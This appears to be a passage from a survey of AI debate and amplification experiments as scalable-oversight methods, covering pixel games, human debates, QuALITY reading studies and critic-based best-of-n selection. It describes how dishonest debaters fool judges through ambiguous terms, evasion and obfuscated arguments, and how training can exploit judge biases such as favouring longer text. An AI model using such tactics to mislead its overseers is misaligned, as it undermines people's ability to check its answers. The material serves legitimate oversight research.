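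Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. Most of the strokes of a 5 are also strokes of an 8, so the best evidence against 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, which the honest player isn't allowed to reveal.

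#### Players that search without learning

These players used Monte Carlo tree search instead of trained networks. The method tries many possible continuations of a game and spends more effort on the promising ones. Before each move, the program explored 10,000 continuations and used the judge to determine how each would end. It ran this search on the test pictures themselves, with unlimited access to the judge. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling the limit where debaters make no errors in generalising from training to new pictures.

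The results therefore show that honesty usually wins the game when both players search hard. The experiment doesn't test whether a network trained on the verdicts would learn to play that well. It also doesn't test whether the network would choose honesty, because the experimenters assigned the roles.

Even this search only approximates perfect play, because a digit with 100 nonzero pixels allows about 858 billion sequences of six moves. Luck in the search also helps the liar, who needs only one of nine lies to succeed, so the experimenters averaged three games for each lie. With a single game per lie, the honest player's success rate fell from 88.9% to 87.7% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 83.8% with four.

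#### Training on the verdicts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that Vojtěch Kovařík then showed how to use debate to train an image classifier. His group first repeated the pixel game with searches of different strengths. Moving second was a very large advantage among weak players, but the advantage mostly disappeared as the search grew stronger. The group suggested that a weak search works better when fewer moves remain.

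Their classifier sees a whole picture and proposes a digit, which a player defends in a debate. If the player wins, the update makes the classifier more likely to propose that digit for that picture; otherwise the classifier stays the same. In the general formula for reinforcement learning, this sets Ψ to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The classifier never received a correct label, but the judge was trained on labelled pictures.

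Training was stable, and the classifier's accuracy rose considerably above the honest player's win rate in the debates that trained it. This can happen when the classifier can't tell which pictures will mislead the judge. Suppose that, over many pictures of a 4, the label 4 wins 60% of its debates, 9 wins 25%, and the other labels win less often. The classifier then gets the most reward by always answering 4, which is right every time. But if the judge reliably mistakes one recognisable style of 4 for a 9, the classifier learns to answer 9 for that style.

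Here a classifier did learn from a debate reward, but the debaters were still search programs that did not learn, and the debates contributed little. To save computation, the search explored only 100 continuations per move, and the experimenters expected such weak debaters to give about the same results as random pixels. The run mainly shows that a classifier can become more accurate than the noisy judge it learns from.

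In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained networks as the players in a small problem of this kind. A weak verifier, which corresponds to the judge, exchanges messages with stronger provers and has to decide whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. The verifier is trained too, so in principle it can learn which questions to ask. In one well-known method, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which graph it was. A capable prover can always answer correctly when the graphs differ, but can only guess when they are the same.

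However, the verifier learns from examples with known answers. Hammond and Adam-Day hope its way of questioning will carry over to unlabeled inputs, and they consider two standards for judging this, average error and error on the worst input. A verifier with a low average error may still have particular inputs on which a prover can reliably fool it, so for safety they would prefer to limit the error on the worst input, though this is harder to achieve.

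### Less tidy questions

In the five puzzles, a question usually splits into smaller questions of the same few kinds. A shortest path breaks into shorter paths, and a power of a permutation into lower powers. Evans and colleagues also point out that the experiment trained a separate model for each puzzle, so no model had to work out which way of splitting suited a given question.

Their example from school algebra is already less uniform. Let g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and ask for the derivative of f at x = 1. One way to split the question is:

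- Write f as a polynomial: 3x³ + x² − 2x.
- Differentiate it: 9x² + 2x − 2.
- Put in x = 1: 9.

These are three different kinds of task, and the person splitting the question has to choose them. Each helper also needs all the information for its part, and someone who passed on f without the definition of g would get no useful reply. Evans and colleagues doubt that people's usual way of solving problems gives the most useful splits, so part of the research would be to find out which splits help most and to train people to produce them. H′ would then have to imitate decisions that vary from person to person, whereas in the puzzles it copied a fixed script. In 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no published work that applied amplification to tasks in natural language.

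The pixel game also avoids language. Revealed pixels are always genuine, so the judge only has to weigh the evidence. In a debate in words, players can also make false statements, and the judge has to decide which statements to believe.

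## Tests with people in place of trained models

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed that people play the AI roles. Two people who know a subject argue before a judge who doesn't, and the experimenters, who know the answer, see which of them the judge believes. This tests the rules of the debate and the judge, without any neural network or training.

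The experiment should test whether the winning strategy is honest. If the debaters are beginners, honest debaters may win only because nobody has practised lying. Irving and Askell therefore suggest letting debaters practise against one another and keeping those who win most. The task also has to suit a debate. The wrong answer must be plausible, neither side should be able to write out a full proof within the length limit, and the judge needs something to check, which rules out topics like a coin flip that only the debaters saw.

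"AI safety via debate" describes a prototype in which both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge sees a blank frame. The debaters can draw rectangles on the frame and describe what is in them, truthfully or not. At the end, each may reveal one pixel of the real photograph. In informal play, the honest debater usually won. But a judge could also win by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent a consistent picture that quickly. A model might not find it hard, in which case a rule that relies on this difficulty would fail when models replaced the people.

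Irving, Askell and others at OpenAI also held a few debates about theoretical computer science. In one, a lay judge who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it, including people who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater.

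### A threshold for judges

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debaters gain by pointing out a judge's bias if the judge will then drop it, but they gain by appealing to the bias if the judge welcomes anything that agrees with it. They conjectured that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and makes the errors of judges below it worse.

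Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If eleven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. For voting between two answers, the threshold is provably one half. For debate, Irving and Askell had only an intuition about the threshold. They warned that the region between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold.

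### Breaking and repairing the rules

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI used debates between people to design better debate rules. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) compares the problem to paying a physicist for answers that look good to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and wrong answers. If a set of rules can get honest answers from the physicist, similar rules might work as a reward for a model.

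The team began with free-text statements of up to 350 characters and recruited judges online, who tended to rush. But even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters for about an hour were unreliable. The team then stopped measuring small improvements over a baseline and set a higher target. It wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and debaters to feel that lying put them at a basic disadvantage. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts.

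From then on the team worked in a cycle. They played debates under the current rules. If the honest debater won reliably, they tried harder to find cases where the rules failed, with more debates and harder questions. If the dishonest debater won, they reduced the failure to a clear example, designed a rule against it and played again.

#### Players who avoid the question

In free-text debates, dishonest players avoided exposure by evading questions. When asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, one player asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. Judges lost track of which objections were still open. Whoever framed the problem first also had an advantage, because a misleading breakdown of the problem can lead to a wrong answer even when each claim in it is true.

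Under the new rules, the players presented their arguments at the same time, each made up of a few short claims, and then objected to each other's claims. A player could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the only topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A liar could no longer steer the discussion away from a weak claim.

#### Claims with two meanings

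Narrowing the debate exposed another trick, which was to use ambiguous terms. For example, a dishonest player could argue that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "Displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air pocket together.

| Step in the argument | Ice alone | Ice and air together |
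|---|---|---|
| The displacement increases | True | False |
| If it increases, the water spills over | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. But the honest player can challenge only one step, and the liar then chooses the meaning that makes that step true. With 250 characters for a whole argument, the honest player often couldn't explain the switch in meaning to the judge.

The team's answer was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken just after the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack. If it consistently says that "displacement" means the ice alone, the honest player challenges the second step. If its answers vary, the honest player shows the judge two that conflict. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time. In theory, it also lets perfect players establish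 answers to problems in NEXP, whose proofs can be exponentially long, rather than only those in PSPACE.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had to approximate the rule. In one version, a player who gets an unexpected answer can rewind the debate to the earlier round, where the opponent commits to an answer, and continue from there. This requires good faith, because a losing player could rewind indefinitely.

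In another version, which the team had not tried, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If A suspects B of changing an answer, B's partner reads the debate up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. A's partner then guesses which answer came from B's partner, and A wins the debate if the guess is correct. A reader noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any side with less than an even chance of winning should challenge. The reader proposed yes-or-no questions instead, with the challenger winning if B and B's partner disagreed, but noted that the challenger could choose a question so obscure that honest partners would disagree too. Another reader added that partners could agree always to answer yes.

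Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples. They had given up statistical comparisons to work faster, so they could not say how much it helped.

#### A flaw that the honest player could not find

Barnes and Christiano later called the next failure an obfuscated argument. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest player, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the distances differed. She could not find the mistake in this argument when she played the honest side, so clearer wording would not have helped.

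### Splitting up work between people

Researchers also used people to test the idea behind amplification. Ought, an AI safety organisation, studied whether a group can solve hard problems when each member sees only a small part of the work. Ought (2018) described two web applications for these experiments. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by posing subquestions, as in amplification. Relay did not impose this structure, so that researchers could see how people would choose to divide a problem.

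In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that suited short turns because it clearly needed a fast test for primes, which somebody could program in ten minutes without understanding the rest. When a problem has no such self-contained part, each new person spends much of the turn working out what the others were doing. Taking part in the relay also changed how the participant documented projects, to make them faster to resume.

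In 2019 Ought moved from producing answers to evaluating experts' work. By October more than 60 participants were contributing a total of over 150 hours a week. In an experiment reported in January 2020, participants assessed short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They caught some arguments for false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was still brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. If people accept each sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they accept all five steps of a sound five-step argument only 59% of the time.

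Scale was another limit. Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, wrote that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research. Amplification relies on very large trees of helpers. If every question splits into five and the splitting goes six levels deep, the bottom level has 15,625 questions. At ten minutes each, these would take about 2,600 hours, which is more than four months of all the work Ought's participants could do in late 2019. A failure with a much smaller tree is therefore weak evidence that a large one would fail. The experiments also left out distillation.

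### Debates about stories

A group at New York University ran a series of studies with people arguing about stories from QuALITY.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three passages from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and whatever else the experimenters gave them.

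| What the judge saw | Accuracy, by type of question |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and selected passages | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, selected passages and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The passages helped, but the arguments added nothing. Of the 91 workers who answered a later survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them because they found them too misleading.

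Since the two writers had not responded to each other, the group next added a round of counter-arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Without arguments, the judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the scoring discouraged guessing, the error rates were almost equal, at 13.7% and 13.3%.

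#### Skilled debaters and a judge who cannot read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed several things at once. Their 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debate team. The judge never saw the story, but could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of checked quotations. In consultancy, the lone expert had twice the space and argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in place of the human experts.

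| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The judge's score is

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is how many times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. Judges in every setting except human debate would therefore have scored better on average by giving up immediately. They were right more often than chance, but they used extra rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong. A judge who gives the right answer only a 10% probability scores −3.3 before any deduction for length.

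The gain of ten percentage points from human debate was barely significant (p = 0.04). With samples this small, the true gain could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The conditions also did not run side by side, because the researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the mix of participants changed over time. Two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and both helped write the study.

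Skill seems to matter more when the player is lying. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised the judge's accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues take these changes as a sign that debate will become more useful as models improve, though neither change was significant by itself.

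In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Practice or a minimum number of rounds might prevent many of these errors. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better liar would presumably make that harder.

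#### Why the studies disagree

Debate may have helped in the later study because the debaters were better, because they could respond to each other for longer, or because the judge could not look at the story. The comparisons also differed. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus selected passages with the passages alone, while Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant who was lying half the time. We can't tell how much the arguments contributed in the later study, because it had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations. The amount of evidence does not explain the gain, since consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but judges in debates saw passages chosen by both sides.

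Judges of these stories also started with no opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people who already had beliefs about scientific and technological discoveries took part in five experiments on those topics. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence that the improvement carried over.

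Prior beliefs can also bias a judge in a consistent direction. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show that a simple oversight protocol helped, and warned that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. In *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examined debate without the imposed structure that the OpenAI team had come to rely on.

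### What human players can miss

If a lie wins in a human debate, that is strong evidence against the rules, since a model could find the same lie. The OpenAI team discovered through human debates that players could exploit ambiguity and arguments too large to check. An honest debater's win is much weaker evidence that the rules work. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. Researchers can't settle this by reading the transcripts, because they would have to invent the missing lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

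Training can also exploit weaknesses too small for a person to notice. In the single-turn study, every ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an argument's answer, whether or not the answer was right. A writer would need more than 10,000 verdicts with the extra words, and about as many without, to detect this effect by trial and error. Gradient training can exploit the effect without detecting it, because if longer arguments win slightly more often, the updates favour length on average. Over a long run the preference can build up, as it did in the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit.

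If people do the judging in the final system, findings about judges should carry over to it better than findings about debaters. A judge who stops too early will do so whether the debater is a person or a model.

Some problems arise only in training. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. If judges then prefer complete honesty to any lie, honesty is the best strategy. But early in training both debaters may be dishonest, and the judge may not reliably reward the one who lies less, so training might not make them more honest.

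They also suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium. A debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own earlier copies, even though the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move, but cannot coordinate in secret. Human debaters could avoid this problem by rewinding in good faith, but a model trained only to win would have no incentive to cooperate.

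## Tests that sample from a model without training it

Before training a model, researchers can have existing models debate and see which outputs the judge rewards, without updating any weights. Sampling usually costs less than training, and learning rates and other training settings can't affect the result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues thought it sensible to check debate this way first, but stressed that the behaviour training would produce is what ultimately matters.

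Samples show which way the reward would push the model at the start of training. If the judge gives correct solutions a higher average reward than incorrect ones, accuracy should rise at first.

A protocol can look safe in sampling and still fail in training, because sampling will usually miss behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. If the model writes a certain misleading argument once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 50 samples has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. A training run that draws 50,000 samples would produce it about five times, and each time the argument won, training would make the model more likely to use it again.

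Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, regards success in sampling as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It may not be necessary, though, because training could teach debaters skills they lack at first. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that extra rounds of argument did not help judges, but noted that trained debaters might learn to use the extra rounds.

### Judges with and without the text

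In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the QuALITY reading questions before judges who could not see the story. The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, a program sampled 16 arguments and kept the one rated most persuasive by another model, which also could not see the story.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
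|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer than for the right one, and they had no opponent to expose them. The debate result was encouraging because training would also select for persuasiveness. But the debaters could show the judge verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotations a liar could invent a different story.

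Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. On tasks where only the debaters could see an article, debate again beat the unaided judge, except when the judge was the weakest model. Giving the judge the article improved accuracy more than debate did. On text tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped a GPT-3.5 judge slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, debate made it less accurate. Since the debaters were the same throughout, hiding the text from the judge probably explains much of the gain that Khan and colleagues found.

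Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that selecting the most persuasive of four arguments did not make judges noticeably more accurate, and they took this as a mildly negative sign for training. They also suspected that the judges were at a disadvantage because they had been trained to answer questions directly, not to assess debates. In 2023, Anthropic described a debate design that addressed this by training the judge extensively on debates about questions with known answers.

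### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the answers.

Some of the failures came from errors in the answer key. In one programming task, the instructions specified a series of dates from a start date to an end date, inclusive. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, and the judge accepted it and was marked wrong. A later review found quality problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

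Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal switched to more reliable tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic decides whether it agrees and explains why. Both then argue further, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

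They scored the judge by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything. In terms of right solutions accepted (TP), wrong ones rejected (TN), wrong ones accepted (FP) and right ones rejected (FN), it is

macro-F1 = ½ [ 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN) ]

If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

The table shows the five pairs of models. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the solution for itself, according to a review of transcripts.

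| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
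| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs. It made no significant difference to the other two, though the experiment could have missed gains there of up to about three to five points.

#### The two conditions

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

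In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly a better classifier than the judge, and the judge scored within three points of the critic after reading its critique. In the two pairs that did not gain, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pair). The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that ability alone was not enough to produce a gain. Judges in the two pairs that did not gain also did less checking of their own when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own check in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 31% in debate.

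From these results we can compute J, the share of right solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, which indicates how strongly training would favour right solutions. In the larger Qwen pair, adding just the critic's opening statement to the solution raised acceptance of right solutions by 1.8 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 35.0, so J rose by 0.37. J rose by 0.33 in the Gemini pair and by 0.25 in the Opus pair, where the gain came mainly from the judge accepting more right solutions. In the two pairs that did not gain, J changed by at most 0.04.

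The opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. In the pairs that improved, adding the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. More text from the proposer's side did not provide the same benefit. On code, giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one made no significant difference in the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

#### How far the result reaches

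Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal caution that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the data don't show what happens when only one fails.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and replacing the judge with a copy of the debaters' model cut it to 3.3. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which was not significant. Debate scores hardly changed while consultancy scores rose, as one would expect if the critic mainly makes up for what the judge can't do alone.

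In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also tested three pairs on mathematics, and two of them scored higher in debate than in consultancy. One was the gpt-oss pair, which had not gained from debate on code. Its judge scored 0.682 in consultancy, 0.746 in debate and 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, so the critic seems only to have undone the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence.

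The same update raises doubts about how independently the judges check. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of a class it identifies correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal think their judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic, though questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. Rubber-stamping is compatible with the high checking rates in the table, because those cover only verdicts that were correct.

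A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly balanced, even if the judge is guessing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal calculated that random judges with the same acceptance rates as their own judges would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference accounts for only about one point of the 14-point gap between debate and consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code.

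The other objection was that letting the critic agree makes the setup a more complicated grader, not an adversarial debate. They accepted that it is not adversarial. The critic in these tests was not rewarded for winning, so any honesty it showed came from its earlier training. The results show how much a cooperative critic can help, but a critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution may become much less informative.

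### Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n selection applies some of the optimisation pressure that training would. The program draws n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, so a larger n increases this pressure.

Researchers don't need to draw new outputs for each n. They can generate one pool of N outputs, have the judge score them all, and calculate how often best-of-n would choose each. Rank the outputs from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, and suppose the program draws n times from the pool, with repeats allowed. The winner has rank r or lower only if every draw does, which has probability (r/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that the winner has rank r − 1 or lower leaves the probability that it has rank r exactly:

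P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

For N = 4 and n = 2, the probabilities from the lowest rank to the highest are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. With n = 10, the top output wins 94% of the time.

Best-of-n cannot make an output more than n times as likely, because P(r) is at most n/N. If a model writes an argument once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-10 will select it at most once in 1,000 runs. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

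#### Adding a critic

With a critic, the program generates several critiques of each solution, and the judge scores the solution after reading each critique. The critic's best-of-m selection picks the critique that leads to the lowest score, so it uses the same formula with the ranking reversed. The average score under that selection becomes the solution's new value, and the proposer's best-of-n selection then ranks solutions by these values.

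Here is an invented example with four solutions and four critiques of each:

| Solution | Truth | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Value, random critique | Value, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| B | right | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| C | right | 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| D | wrong | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

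Only one of the critiques of A finds its flaw. The best-of-2 critic chooses that one with probability 7/16 and the others with probabilities 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so A's value is

(7 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.9)/16 = 0.44

In this example, adding a critic helps, and optimising the critic helps further. Without critiques, A ranks first, and a best-of-2 proposer gets a right solution 50% of the time. With a random critique, B overtakes A and the figure rises to 62.5%. With a best-of-2 critic, C also overtakes A and it rises to 75%.

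### Optimising the proposer and the critic separately

Arcadia Alignment used this method to find out which parts of a debate improve the proposer's answers. The researchers could set n and m independently, whereas a training run would change both players at once.

Their main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both players and a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. The judge had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total it gave to both words. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of grid puzzles; and miniF2F, a set of mathematical statements to prove in the Lean proof language. The researchers chose questions that the proposer solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

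Each question used 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 calls to the debaters' model and costs about $500, plus $3 for the judge, so 28 questions would cost about $14,000. Adding another turn with 20 samples per rebuttal would raise the cost to roughly $10,000 per question, so the method is cheap only for short debates.

#### What each round added

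With no critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the same selection made the proposer win more often but give correct solutions less often, a clear case of overfitting to the judge.

Adding a critic generally made the proposer more accurate. On programming and Lean proofs, it reduced the overfitting and lowered the proposer's win rate. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and the grid puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate, so the rebuttals seem to have led the judge to accept more wrong proofs.

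Extra rounds also add computation. To control for this, the researchers gave a lone proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and the grid puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

The broad pattern also held with other debaters and judges, and on another 30 questions chosen at random from those the proposer sometimes solved.

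#### No clear gain from a stronger critic

On all three tasks, optimising the critic with best-of-10 made no detectable difference to the proposer's average accuracy, and neither did optimising the rebuttals.

Results varied across the ten programming problems. A stronger critic helped on five of them, typically by finding a numerical counterexample. On another, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

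One of the successes is less reassuring because the critique that persuaded the judge contained a wrong calculation. The problem asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. Two critiques tested the formula on a centre point with two neighbours, where it gives 6. One critic also calculated 6, concluded that the formula worked there, and could not produce a counterexample. The judge still gave the solution a score of 0.59. The other critic calculated 4, declared the formula wrong, and brought the score down to zero. The correct number is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the second, so the formula and the second critic's calculation were both wrong. Selection favoured the second critique because it presented a definite counterexample,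 and a judge that answers in one word cannot check the arithmetic.

A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests another reason why optimisation added so little. To score a solution against an unoptimised critic, the method averages the judge's verdicts over a pool of critiques. This averaging had a large effect, and choosing the strongest critique usually added little more. Part of the benefit of a critic round may therefore come from averaging many verdicts on each solution, and a training run that drew only one critique per solution would not get that part.

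Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that optimising the critic helps. Small gains would be hard to detect, because stronger selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates noisier. The questions may also have been too easy, since an ordinary critic and rebuttal already brought the proposer close to its ceiling on some tasks. To save money, Arcadia Alignment also gave the debaters no private reasoning. A critic would often list several supposed flaws and withdraw them before it reached a real one, which probably made it less convincing to the judge. Training runs on mathematics, in which the critic also learns, test more directly whether optimising the critic helps.

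#### Is this enough pressure?

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-10 is a useful stand-in for training because it changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single training step would, and was strong enough to produce overfitting. It also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy follows a similar curve as the win rate rises under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning goes further along it. If so, the slope of a best-of-n curve should carry over to training better than its final accuracy. The researchers note that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

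Best-of-n also selects an answer to each question separately, so a habit that slightly raises the judge's score on every question can't grow stronger from one question to the next, as it can in training.

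## Training language models to split up tasks

For amplification to work on ordinary questions, a model has to ask useful subquestions, answer them well and combine the answers correctly. In the 2018 puzzles, a script chose the subquestions and the rule for combining answers. Later experiments trained language models to do more of this work themselves.

### Summarising whole books

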